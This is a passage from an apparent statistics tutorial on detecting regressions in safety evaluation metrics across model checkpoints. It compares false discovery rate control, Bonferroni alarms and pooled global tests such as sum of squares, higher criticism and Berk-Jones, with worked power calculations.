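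This matters to a developer who sees only the alarms. Suppose 10 runs out of 100 contain a regression and BH at the 5% level detects a regression in all 10. The 90 healthy runs produce 4.5 false alarms on average, so about 31% of all alarms come from runs where nothing regressed. That fraction grows as regressions become rarer, even though the FDR never exceeds 5% in any run.

BH also doesn't identify which entries are false. A metric with a p-value of 0.00001 is more likely to be a real regression than one that barely met its threshold, but the 5% applies to the list as a whole. The obvious way to find the false entries is to retest the flagged metrics with fresh prompts on the checkpoints before and after the suspected change, which takes little work when the list is short.

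FDR control does not limit missed regressions, since a procedure that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. At checkpoint 42 of the running example, BH would miss each real regression roughly nine times out of ten, so an empty list is weak evidence of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on the power of the tests, which the developer has to calculate separately for the smallest regression that would matter.

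### Severe metrics and costly halts

BH treats all metrics alike, but a regression on weapons assistance usually matters more than one on mild rudeness. The developer can give each metric a weight before the run, with the weights averaging one, and apply BH to each p-value divided by its weight. The replacement argument still applies, so an unchanged metric with weight w contributes at most w·α/m to the false share, and these contributions add up to at most α.

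In the 20-metric example, suppose the developer gives five severe metrics a weight of 2 and the other 15 a weight of 2/3. Suppose also that the metric with a p-value of 0.031 is severe and the four with smaller p-values are not. The weighted p-values of these five metrics are 0.0015, 0.006, 0.0155, 0.018 and 0.027. BH again flags four metrics, but the list now includes the severe one and leaves out the ordinary one whose original p-value was 0.018. Weighting makes regressions on severe metrics easier to detect and other regressions harder to detect, but a false flag on a severe metric still counts the same as any other.

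The choice between FDR and FWER depends on how the flagged metrics will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend FDR control for screening, where a second stage checks the candidates and too many false leads would burden it. They consider FWER control important when one false rejection is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. A list of regressed metrics that goes to a team for investigation is a form of screening, so FDR control suits it.

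For automatic halts, the choice between FDR and FWER control depends on which metrics can halt the run. If any flag can, a halt is unjustified only when nothing has regressed, and in that case controlling the FDR also controls the FWER. This is no longer true when only severe metrics can halt the run. Suppose BH at the 5% level tests 100 metrics and flags 20 minor ones that have really regressed. The p-value threshold for flagging a 21st metric is then 21 × 0.0005, or 0.0105. If five severe metrics are unchanged and independent, the chance that at least one of them meets this threshold and halts the run is about 5%. Under Bonferroni it would be 0.25%, so the real but minor regressions have made a false halt about 20 times as likely.

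The developer can avoid this by splitting the 5% error budget between two groups of metrics. Bonferroni at 2.5% gives each of the five severe metrics a threshold of 0.005, and BH at 2.5% covers the other 95. The chance of any false alarm in an unchanged run is still at most 5%, and minor regressions no longer affect the threshold for a halt.

### Correlated metrics

The proof above assumes independent p-values, which is unrealistic for metrics from one model. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that BH still controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). Roughly, a higher test statistic for an unchanged metric must never make high statistics for the other metrics less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, PRDS holds if no unchanged metric is negatively correlated with any other.

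Safety metrics can violate this condition. If a battery tracks both harmful compliance and needless refusals, a random swing towards caution lowers the first and raises the second. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs one-sided cases in which the unchanged metrics are positively correlated with one another but negatively correlated with the changed ones. At a nominal level of 5%, the FDR in the worst of these cases is at least 8.1%.

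BH can also fail to control the FDR with two-sided tests, which look for changes in either direction. Many statisticians believed that it controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests under any correlation, but Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In that counterexample, the FDR is above 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%. Lei then showed that BH can fail at every nominal level and that the worst-case FDR at a nominal 5% is at least 6.3%.

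These cases are carefully constructed, and milder ones raise the FDR little, if at all. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, calculates the FDR for 199 unchanged metrics and one changed metric. The correlation is 0.09 between unchanged metrics and −0.3 between each of them and the changed one. For one-sided tests, the FDR is 0.988 times the nominal level at 5% and 1.011 times the nominal level at 0.5%.

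To control the false discovery rate under any dependence among the p-values, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide α by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 100 metrics the sum is about 5.19, so a 5% level becomes 0.96% and the threshold for the smallest p-value falls from 0.0005 to about 0.0001. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that this correction substantially reduces power and that people often use plain BH even where PRDS does not hold.

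When few metrics regress, Bonferroni is a better choice than Benjamini-Yekutieli. It controls the FWER under any dependence, and the FDR is never larger than the FWER. In a battery of 100 metrics, the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold exceeds Bonferroni's only from the sixth rank on, so if only three metrics have regressed, Benjamini-Yekutieli will usually flag fewer of them. In the 20-metric example, it flags one metric and Bonferroni flags two. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves an FDR bound for BH without the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction under certain kinds of negative dependence. The e-BH variant replaces p-values with a different measure of evidence and needs no assumption about dependence.

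Dependence between metrics can also raise the false alarm rate. Under the worst dependence, the Simes test with 100 metrics at a nominal 5% could raise a false alarm in up to 26% of unchanged runs, though Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the distribution that reaches this limit as bizarre and rarely encountered. For two-sided normal tests, Wei proves that the false alarm rate never exceeds e (about 2.72) times the nominal level, or 13.6% here, however many metrics there are. The rate may never exceed the nominal level. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) proves this for any fixed number of tests when the nominal level is small enough, but the general question is open.

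These results for normal statistics don't apply directly to changepoint tests, whose p-values come from a maximum over many splits. For the alarm, the developer can shuffle whole checkpoints, keeping all the metrics from each checkpoint together to preserve their correlations. Recalculating the Simes p-value after each shuffle shows how small it gets by chance. As with a single metric, the checkpoints have to be independent. The method calibrates only the alarm, not the share of false positives in the list.

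### The false share in a single run

Even when correlation leaves the FDR unchanged, it can make individual lists much less predictable. In an extreme case, a battery contains 100 copies of one unchanged metric. All 100 p-values are equal, so BH at 5% flags every copy in one run out of 20 and none in the others. The FDR is exactly 5%, but when the list is wrong it has 100 false entries. Several flags on closely related metrics may therefore reflect the same evidence.

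Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, measures this effect for weaker correlations. Shared noise can spread out the test statistics of all the unchanged metrics, which produces many false flags, or squeeze them together, which produces very few. In simulations with 10,000 two-sided tests, a tenth of which had real effects, the standard deviation of the share of flags that were false was 13% of that share's nominal average when the tests were independent. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the standard deviation rose to 58% of the nominal average, though the actual average barely changed.

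Sun also simulated 1,000 data sets with noise from real gene measurements, where the typical correlation was 0.28. BH at a level of 10% had an average false share of 8%, below its limit. But the false share averaged 27% in the fifth of the data sets where it was highest, and 1.5% in the fifth where it was lowest. Sun's theory covers large sets of tests in which BH rejects a substantial fraction, so these figures don't carry over to a battery with three regressed metrics. With so few, the false share varies widely even without correlation, because one false flag alongside three real ones makes it 25%.

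## Tests that pool all metrics into one verdict

A global test reduces the whole table of counts to one number and raises an alarm if that number is too large. Most global tests start from the standardised gap between a metric's averages before and after a candidate split:

z_j(t) = √(t(T − t)/T) × (average of metric j after t − average before t) / σ_j

Here σ_j is the noise in metric j at a single checkpoint. If nothing has changed, z_j(t) approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it usually lies between −2 and 2. In the running example, the three regressed metrics have gaps of about 4.5 at the true changepoint, and the other 97 gaps are noise. Global tests differ in how they combine these 100 gaps into one number, and therefore in how much weight they give one large shift relative to many small ones.

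### Adding up the squares

De and Mukherjee use a CUSUM in which each average is a list of m numbers, one per metric:

C(δ) = max over t of [(t/T)(1 − t/T)]^δ × ‖average before t − average after t‖

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the list's overall size. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. On raw counts, the noisiest metrics dominate this sum. With 200 prompts, a metric with an unsafe rate of 50% has a variance of 50, compared with 9.5 for a metric at 5%. Dividing each metric by its σ_j removes the imbalance. With δ = 1/2, the squared norm is then proportional to the sum of the z_j(t)². Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2019), in *High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Under Sparse Alternatives*, standardise this sum and call it the linear statistic:

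L(t) = (Σ z_j(t)² − m) / √(2m)

If the metrics are independent and unchanged, the sum has a chi-square distribution with mean m and variance 2m, so L(t) has mean 0 and variance 1.

A few large shifts can add as much to the sum as many small ones. Three metrics with gaps of 4.5 add about 61, and so do 61 metrics with gaps of 1. If the date of the change were known, a 5% test on the sum would detect either change about 96% of the time. A Bonferroni alarm on the separate metrics would almost always detect the three large shifts, but would detect the 61 small ones only about half the time.

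The sum is poor at detecting sparse changes in large batteries because every unchanged metric adds noise. Each one adds 1 to the sum on average, which the test can subtract, but this contribution varies randomly with a standard deviation of √2. For 100 metrics, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, well below a signal of 61. If the developer adds 900 unchanged metrics, the noise rises to 45 and the signal stays at 61. The sum's chance of detecting the change falls from 96% to 38%, while the Bonferroni alarm's falls only from 99.9% to 98%.

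Squaring also removes the sign of each gap, so a developer who cares only about regressions has to set negative gaps to zero first. Adding the gaps without squaring them would be worse, because improvements would cancel out regressions.

The noise level σ_j must be estimated from the same data, and a changepoint inflates the ordinary variance estimate. In the running example it adds about 33% to the estimated variance of a regressed metric, which would shrink its gap from 4.5 to 3.9. *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing* (Yan, Zhuang and Feng, 2026) avoids most of this inflation by estimating the variance from differences between successive observations. A single jump affects only one of the 59 differences and adds 1% to the estimate. But positive correlation between neighbouring checkpoints makes the differences too small, and if that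 correlation is 0.5, the method recovers only half the true variance.

The choice of norm affects which changes the test detects best. *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (2025) notes that larger exponents tend to suit sparse changes and smaller ones dense changes. One gap of 4.5 counts as much as about 20 gaps of 1 when the gaps are squared, and about 8,300 when they are raised to the sixth power. As the exponent grows, the norm approaches the largest single gap.

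### Hotelling's test and the covariance matrix

The sum of squares ignores correlations between metrics. Hotelling's statistic takes them into account through the covariance matrix S, which records how much each metric varies and how each pair varies together. Let D(t) be the list of raw differences between the averages after and before t. The changepoint version is

max over t of (t(T − t)/T) × D(t)ᵀ S⁻¹ D(t)

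Multiplying by S⁻¹ has the same effect as first whitening the metrics, which means transforming them so that their noise is uncorrelated and equally large. Suppose two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, and one regresses by 3 standard errors while the other does not change. Whitening raises the squared gap from 9 to 25 because the metrics normally move together, which makes the divergence surprising. If both regress by 3 standard errors, whitening lowers the squared gap from 18 to 10, because shared noise often moves them together.

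To use the test, the developer has to estimate S. For 100 metrics, S has 5,050 distinct entries, and the table has only 6,000 counts. With 60 checkpoints, the estimate captures variation in at most 59 independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 41 or more is zero, so the estimate has no inverse.

Using a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions with zero variance, doesn't fix the test. With at least 59 metrics, some combination of them will almost always perfectly separate the checkpoints before any given split from those after it. The statistic then equals 60 at every split, whether or not anything has changed.

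The estimated covariance matrix is also unreliable when there are only slightly fewer metrics than checkpoints. For 50 independent metrics with equal variances and 60 checkpoints, random matrix theory predicts that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue will be about 1% of the true value. Inverting the matrix would magnify noise in the corresponding direction about a hundredfold.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Adaptable High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Ridge Regularization*, replace S⁻¹ with (S + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λ to every variance keeps the smallest variances away from zero. A small λ keeps the test close to Hotelling's, and a very large one turns it back into an unwhitened sum of squares. The best λ depends on how the unknown shift lines up with the noise, so they compute a standardised statistic for a small, a medium and a large λ and use the largest of the three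 statistics.

A changepoint also inflates the variance estimates in S. In the running example, the three regressions roughly double the estimated variance in the direction of the shift, so whitening partly cancels the signal. Li and Xu set the scale of λ without the largest eigenvalues (the variances in the directions that vary most) because a changepoint may have inflated them, but S itself still includes the shift.

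Li and Xu's method is meant for dense changes, and shrinkage does not make it better suited to a few large shifts. It also needs enough data on both sides of the split. In their simulations, they require each segment to contain at least 10% of the series, which would rule out detecting a regression that starts in the last five of 60 checkpoints.

### Searching for the best subset

If the developer knew which metrics had regressed, the best approach would be to add up only their squares. Enikeeva and Harchaoui's scan statistic searches for the subset instead. For each possible number k of changed metrics, it takes the k metrics with the largest squared gaps:

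S_k(t) = (sum of the k largest z_j(t)² − k) / √(2k)

The best subset of size k always consists of the k metrics with the largest squares, so sorting the metrics once per split is enough to find it. Trying every subset of 100 metrics would mean checking 161,700 subsets of size three and about 17 trillion of size ten.

The threshold still has to allow for the search. Enikeeva and Harchaoui raise an alarm if S_k(t) exceeds

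H_k = √(2/k) × log N_k + √(2 log N_k)

for any k and t. N_k is the number of subsets of size k, multiplied by 2Tk²/α. With T = 60, k = 3 and α = 0.025, the three largest squares must add up to about 65. Three regressed metrics in the running example would produce about 64 on average, so the scan would miss them roughly half the time, even though the three largest squares at a single split of an unchanged run add up to only about 18.

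The formula is stricter than necessary because it treats the many overlapping subsets as separate chances for a false alarm. Enikeeva and Harchaoui therefore use simulated thresholds in most of their simulations. They run the scan alongside the linear statistic, which is better when many metrics shift, and test each at half the error level. Even with simulated thresholds for the scan, the combined test raises false alarms at only about half its nominal rate.

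Yan and colleagues also add up the k largest squares, but they fix k in advance, either as a number or as a share of the battery. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum, and setting it to m, the number of metrics, gives the full sum. Fixing k avoids the penalty for trying every subset size, but the test works best if the developer's guess at k is roughly right.

### Mixture weights

Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce the influence of small gaps instead of leaving them out. They assume that each metric has changed with probability p₀ and add up

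log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(z²/2))

over all metrics, with negative gaps set to zero. The term exp(z²/2) is the likelihood ratio for a shift of the best-fitting size: how much more probable the data are with that shift than without it. Xie and Siegmund compute z for online data with a known baseline, but the same function works for a complete table. *Detecting simultaneous variant intervals in aligned sequences* (2011) had already used it offline, for shifts in either direction, and found it more stable and often slightly more powerful than a weighted sum of chi-squares.

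With p₀ = 1 the formula reduces to half the square of the gap. Smaller values of p₀ suppress small gaps much more than large ones:

| Gap z | Contribution with p₀ = 1 | With p₀ = 0.1 | With p₀ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.29 | 1.30 |
| 4.5 | 10.13 | 7.82 | 6.62 |

One gap of 4.5 therefore contributes as much as about 20 gaps of 1 when p₀ is 1, about 125 when it is 0.1 and about 340 when it is 0.03. A large gap contributes about z²/2 − log(1/p₀). Xie and Siegmund also define a version with a hard cutoff, which uses exactly this difference and counts a metric only if the result is positive. With p₀ = 0.1, only gaps above about 2.1 count.

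The weights reduce the noise from unchanged metrics, so the alarm threshold can be much lower. Lowering p₀ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the average total contribution of 100 unchanged metrics from 25 to 5.3, and its standard deviation from 5.6 to 2.0. For 100 data streams and an average of one false alarm per 5,000 observations, Xie and Siegmund set the threshold at 53.5 for p₀ = 1 and 19.5 for p₀ = 0.1. If only the largest z²/2 counts, the threshold is 12.8.

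Global tests respond differently to the same change, as these thresholds show. The table below gives the gap each regressed metric needs for the total to reach the threshold. It assumes that the regressed metrics have equal gaps and no noise, and that each of the other metrics contributes its average amount.

| Regressed metrics out of 100 | Largest gap only | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 | Sum of squares, p₀ = 1 |
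|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The calculation somewhat understates how well the maximum detects several regressions, because chance will usually push at least one of the regressed metrics well above its expected gap. The sum of squares can miss a single regression, but that is not a reason to reject all global tests, because the mixture performs much closer to the maximum in that case.

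The mixture is also not very sensitive to p₀. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.03 raises the log-likelihood evidence a stream needs before it adds much to the total only from 2.3 to 3.5. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) proves a related result for changes of known size. The rule's extra delay over a detector that knows which streams changed stays bounded as false alarms become rarer, whatever the value of p₀. The paper also shows that p₀ can't be interpreted as the actual share of changed streams, so the developer should treat it as a tuning setting.

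### Counting small p-values

Higher criticism looks at how many metrics have small p-values. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that 250 tests would produce 12.5 by chance. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* extends the comparison to many significance levels at once. With the p-values in increasing order, the statistic is

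HC = max over i of √m × (i/m − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

The fraction i/m is the share of metrics with p-values up to p(i), and p(i) is the share expected by chance. The denominator scales the excess of the first share over the second by its usual random variation. The maximum runs over the smaller p-values, for example the lower half.

Suppose 15 metrics out of 100 have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.03. Chance would produce three in that range, so the excess is about 7 standard deviations. The smallest p-value is 0.002, so neither Bonferroni nor BH flags anything at the 5% level, and the Simes p-value is 0.20. Higher criticism detects the excess of moderately small p-values, even though none of them would be convincing alone.

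A single tiny p-value can also trigger HC. If the smallest of 100 p-values is 0.00001, HC is at least 31.6. A standard normal variable would practically never be that large, but this happens in about 0.1% of unchanged runs, because the chance that the smallest p-value alone pushes HC above a large value x is about 1/x². The threshold has to be high enough to allow for these chance extremes, which makes the test less sensitive to changes in many metrics.

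A variant, HC⁺, takes the maximum only over p-values above 1/m, which is 0.01 for 100 metrics. Smaller p-values still count towards the rank i, but how small they are no longer matters. This helps in large problems, where the most useful evidence often lies among the moderately small p-values, but it is risky for a small safety battery. If three regressed metrics have p-values below 0.01, and one unchanged metric does too, as expected by chance, the total is four instead of one. However severe the three regressions are, that excess is about 3.0 standard deviations, which is below the 5% threshold of about 3.2 given by the paper's approximation.

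The Berk-Jones statistic makes the same comparison but measures the excess by how improbable it is:

BJ = max over i of m × K(i/m, p(i)), where K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The function K measures how poorly a probability of y explains an observed share of x. The two examples show how this differs from higher criticism:

| Evidence in a battery of 100 | HC | BJ | Chance in an unchanged run |
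|---|---|---|---|
| One p-value of 0.00001 | 31.6 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 15 p-values up to 0.03 | 7.0 | 12.9 | about 3 in 10 million |

Higher criticism ranks the single p-value as stronger evidence, although it is much more likely to occur by chance. Berk-Jones ranks the two correctly. In theory, both tests can detect the same range of sparse changes in very large batteries, so the difference matters mainly in batteries of ordinary size. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, has the same weakness as the sum of squares when few metrics change.

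Xiang and Gao (2024), in *Sharp phase transitions in high-dimensional changepoint detection*, adapt Berk-Jones to an unknown changepoint. They compute it at a grid of candidate splits and subtract 2 log(number of candidates) from the largest value. The splits are close together near the ends of the series and can be further apart in the middle, where neighbouring splits share most of their data. Their proof uses a threshold above 4 log m, which is 18.4 for 100 metrics. Even the 15 small p-values above would not produce a statistic that large, so a real battery needs a threshold from simulation or shuffling.

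Tests that combine the metrics at each split work best if the regressions start at the same checkpoint. In a run of 60 checkpoints, a metric that changes after checkpoint 30 retains 71% of its gap, and half of its squared gap, at a split after checkpoint 40. A developer who expects staggered regressions can instead run a separate changepoint test on each metric, so that each can have its own changepoint, and apply higher criticism or Berk-Jones to the resulting p-values.

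### Covering both sparse and dense changes

The developer rarely knows in advance how many metrics will regress. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) therefore combines a sum, which accumulates moderate shifts, with a maximum, which keeps strong shifts that a sum would dilute. It uses the Cauchy combination test, which averages cot(πp) over the component p-values and converts the average back to a p-value. A small p-value has a very large cotangent, so it dominates the average. For example, p-values of 0.001 and 0.4 combine to about 0.002.

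The extra test therefore reduces power about as much as a Bonferroni correction for two tests. The loss can be larger when one p-value is extremely close to 1, because its cotangent is large and negative and can cancel the evidence from the other test. Yan and colleagues use the same rule to combine a test with a fixed k and one with a fixed share of the battery. Xie and Siegmund propose running two mixtures in parallel, such as one with p₀ = 0.02 and one with p₀ = 0.33, and raising an alarm when either reaches its threshold.

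### Setting the threshold by shuffling checkpoints

Formula-based thresholds often assume that metrics are independent. If every pair of unchanged metrics instead has a correlation of 0.3, the sum of squares still averages 100, but its standard deviation rises from 14 to about 45. A 5% chi-square test at a known split would then raise a false alarm about 18% of the time.

De and Mukherjee set the threshold by permutation. They shuffle whole columns of the table and recalculate the global statistic each time, repeating the search over all splits. This procedure works for every statistic in this section.

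The threshold then reflects the correlation between metrics without requiring an estimate of the covariance matrix, as with the shuffled Simes alarm. This corrects the false alarm rate but does not restore the lost power. With correlations of 0.3, the signal of 61 from the three regressed metrics is only about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise.

Shuffling also destroys correlation between successive checkpoints, so the threshold is too low if neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. This error is especially harmful to a sum, because it accumulates across the battery. Suppose the correlation between successive checkpoints is only 0.1 and the metrics are independent. At the true split of the running example, this raises the variance of each gap by about 21%. The false alarm rate of a Bonferroni alarm with a nominal 5% level rises to about 13%, and that of the sum of squares to about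 40%. Slow drift in healthy metrics has a similar effect. If 61 metrics drift harmlessly by one standard error each, the sum of squares is about as large as it would be after three serious regressions.

*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) replaces the ordinary variance of each metric with its long-run variance, which includes the correlation between nearby observations. To estimate it, the developer has to choose a bandwidth, which is the number of checkpoints over which the correlation may extend. The estimator uses differences between observations, so T checkpoints and a bandwidth of ℓ leave T − 6ℓ usable terms. With 60 checkpoints and a bandwidth of 5, only 30 terms remain for each metric, which makes the correction noisy. Healthy reference runs are a better source for the threshold if the developer has enough of them, because they contain the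 correlation both over time and between metrics.

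## How many metrics must shift before pooling wins

A Bonferroni alarm depends only on the largest gap, while a sum-of-squares alarm uses all of them. Which alarm detects more depends mainly on s, the number of metrics that shift, and μ, the size of each shift in standard errors. The calculations below start with the simplest case, in which the m metrics are independent and the developer knows the date of the possible change. Each metric has a single gap, and a shift raises the gap's expected value from zero to μ.

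### Where the two alarms break even

If no metric has shifted, the sum of squared gaps across the m metrics has mean m and standard deviation √(2m). If s metrics shift by μ, the mean rises by s·μ². The test can detect this rise only if it is large compared with the noise, so s·μ² must be at least of order √m. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, as m grows, the test's error rates approach zero if s·μ²/√m grows without limit, and the test becomes no better than guessing if this ratio shrinks to zero.

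The largest of m unchanged gaps is usually close to √(2 log m), so a single shifted metric stands out once its shift μ is near that value. To detect the same shift, the sum of squares needs μ of order m^(1/4), which grows faster. Between 100 and 10,000 metrics, 2 log m rises from 9.2 to 18.4, while √m, the corresponding order of μ² for the sum, rises from 10 to 100. At 100 metrics, m^(1/4) is 3.2 and √(2 log m) is 3.0, but the sum does worse than this comparison suggests because m^(1/4) leaves out a constant factor. For an 80% chance of detecting a single shift among 100 metrics at the 5% level, the sum needs a shift of 6.4 and Bonferroni needs one of 4.3.

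Substituting μ² = 2 log m into s·μ² = √m puts the break-even point at only one metric out of 100. This estimate is too low because it omits the constant and because Bonferroni has more chances of raising an alarm when several metrics shift. The next table accounts for both effects and gives the shift that each affected metric needs for an 80% chance of an alarm, with two-sided tests at the 5% level.

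| Shifted metrics out of 100 | Bonferroni | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.29 | 6.37 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 1.85 | 1.16 |

The two tests break even when about five of 100 metrics shift. For 1,000 metrics, the same calculation gives about 15. Both numbers are roughly half the square root of the number of metrics, so the break-even share falls from 5% to 1.5%.

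Pooling breaks even with fewer shifted metrics when the shifts are too weak for either test to detect reliably. At checkpoint 42 of the running example, the three regressed metrics have expected gaps of about 1.8, and each test would raise an alarm about 17% of the time. Bonferroni's advantage with three shifted metrics appears only as more evidence accumulates.

### Three worked cases

The three cases below again use 100 metrics, two-sided tests at the 5% level and a known changepoint. In the last column, a developer runs both tests at 2.5% each and raises an alarm if either rejects.

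| Change | Total s·μ² | Sum of squares | Bonferroni | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metric shifts by 4 | 16 | 29% | 71% | at least 64% |
| Three metrics shift by 3 | 27 | 54% | 69% | at least 59% |
| Twenty metrics shift by 1.5 | 45 | 86% | 41% | at least 78% |

The sum-of-squares test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 124.3, the 5% threshold of a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. One shift of 4 raises the average sum from 100 to 116, still below the threshold. Bonferroni raises an alarm when any gap exceeds 3.48, and a metric that has shifted by 4 exceeds that about 70% of the time. False flags among the other 99 metrics raise Bonferroni's chance of an alarm by about one more percentage point.

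In the last case, each of the twenty shifted metrics has only a 2.4% chance of exceeding 3.48. The chance that at least one does is 38%, and false flags raise the chance of any flag to 41%. The average sum of squares is 145, well above its threshold. The Simes alarm would do slightly better than Bonferroni when several metrics shift.

Running both tests lowers power by at most about ten percentage points compared with running only the better one. Choosing the wrong test lowers it by 42 points in the first case and 45 in the third. A developer who only wants an alarm and can't predict s should therefore run both.

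The sum-of-squares test's power depends on the shifts only through the total of their squares, s·μ², but Bonferroni's also depends on how that total is divided among the metrics. Three shifts of 3 have the same total, 27, as one shift of 5 and two of 1. The sum-of-squares test detects either pattern 54% of the time, while Bonferroni detects the equal shifts 69% of the time and the unequal ones 94% of the time. One severe regression accompanied by a few mild ones therefore favours testing each metric separately.

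When many metrics regress and few improve, a plain sum of the gaps has more power than the sum of squares. Xiang and Gao find that restricting the test to one direction lowers the detection limit for dense changes but not for sparse ones. With 30 shifted metrics out of 100, a plain sum needs shifts of 0.83 for 80% power, while the sum of squares needs 1.16.

Pooling metrics within small groups can detect a regression more often than either per-metric tests or a single global test. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) studies data in which k measurements with independent noise always shift together. Averaging them before testing makes the shift √k times as large in standard errors. Suppose 100 metrics form 25 groups of four, and all four metrics in one group shift by 2 standard errors. Bonferroni on the separate metrics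 and the sum of squares each detect this less than 30% of the time, while Bonferroni on the 25 group averages detects it 83% of the time. The developer has to define the groups in advance, for example by putting four sets of weapons prompts together. The gain shrinks if the noise is correlated across metrics in a group.

### The detection boundary

Neither alarm is ideal when the number of shifted metrics lies between a handful and √m. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* calculates how small a shift any test could detect in this range. It writes the number of shifted metrics as s = m^(1−β) and the size of each shift as μ = √(2r·log m), so fewer metrics shift as β grows, and each shift is larger as r grows. For 100 metrics, β = 1 corresponds to one shifted metric, β = 3/4 to about three and β = 1/2 to ten.

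The boundary follows from counting the gaps above some level √(2q·log m). Leaving out factors that grow only logarithmically, the argument goes like this:

- About m^(1−q) unchanged metrics exceed the level, and chance moves that count by about m^((1−q)/2).
- If the level is above μ, about m^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) shifted metrics exceed it.
- The second count stands out from the chance variation in the first if (1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² is positive.

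The developer can choose the level q that makes this expression largest. For weak shifts the best choice is q = 4r, which is a level of 2μ. It may seem odd to look so far above the typical shifted metric, but unchanged metrics become rare even faster than shifted ones as the level rises. The expression then equals r − (β − 1/2). Once r exceeds 1/4, a level of 2μ would be above almost every gap in the battery, so the best choice is q = 1, which is the usual size of the largest unchanged gap. Together the two cases give the smallest detectable r:

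ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that the errors of higher criticism vanish as m grows when the shifts are above this boundary. Every test fails below it. The largest gap provides evidence only at q = 1, so its limit is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range, and the Simes alarm has the same limit. Both are therefore asymptotically optimal when β is at least 3/4, which means up to about three shifted metrics out of 100. Higher criticism can detect weaker shifts than either when between about three and ten metrics shift. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that when more metrics shift, the sum of squares is optimal in order of magnitude for changes in either direction.

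For 100 metrics, the theoretical advantage of higher criticism is small when few metrics have shifted. With three shifted metrics, the detection limit is a shift of 1.55 for every test in this comparison except the sum of squares. With five, it is 1.18 for higher criticism and 1.24 for the largest gap, and with seven, it is 0.84 and 1.06. At ten, the formula for higher criticism gives zero. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) explains that this means only that the required shift is no longer proportional to √(log m), not that every shift is detectable.

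These limits are guides to very large batteries. The gaps of 1.8 at checkpoint 42 are above the limit of 1.55, yet Bonferroni detects the change only 17% of the time. The exponent β is also a crude description of a small battery. With infinitely many metrics, doubling the number that shift would leave β unchanged, but with 100 metrics, going from three to six lowers it from 0.76 to 0.61.

The original paper warns that even ten billion tests can be too few for the theory to be a good description. With β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, a change is detectable in theory. In a battery of that size, these values would mean 100,000 shifts of about 1.5. The expected excess of large gaps would then be 2.3 standard deviations, which is below the higher criticism threshold of about 2.5.

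The advantage of higher criticism also depends on the shifts being equal. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that when shifts are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest gap and higher criticism have the same limit for every β above 1/2, because a few of the shifts are large by chance. Cai and Wu (2014), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, find something similar for shifts that vary around a common scale, where the limit depends on the largest possible shift instead of the average one. Regressions in a real battery will surely differ in size, so higher criticism probably has a smaller advantage over the alarm from a BH list than the equal-shift formula suggests. Cai and Wu also extend the boundary well beyond normal data, which matters for metrics that count rare behaviours.

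Correlation changes the detection limit in some batteries but not in others. Jin and Ke find that the limit stays the same if each metric has a direct statistical relationship with only a few others, which isn't the case when all the metrics share noise. They measure a shift against the noise that remains after predicting the metric from the rest of the battery. When every pair of metrics has the same correlation, *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* finds that correlation can make detection easier or harder, depending on how many metrics change. If the correlation is 0.3, subtracting the battery's average from each metric removes the shared noise and raises an isolated gap of 4.5 to about 5.4. But if every metric shifts together, the same subtraction removes the signal.

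### When the date is unknown

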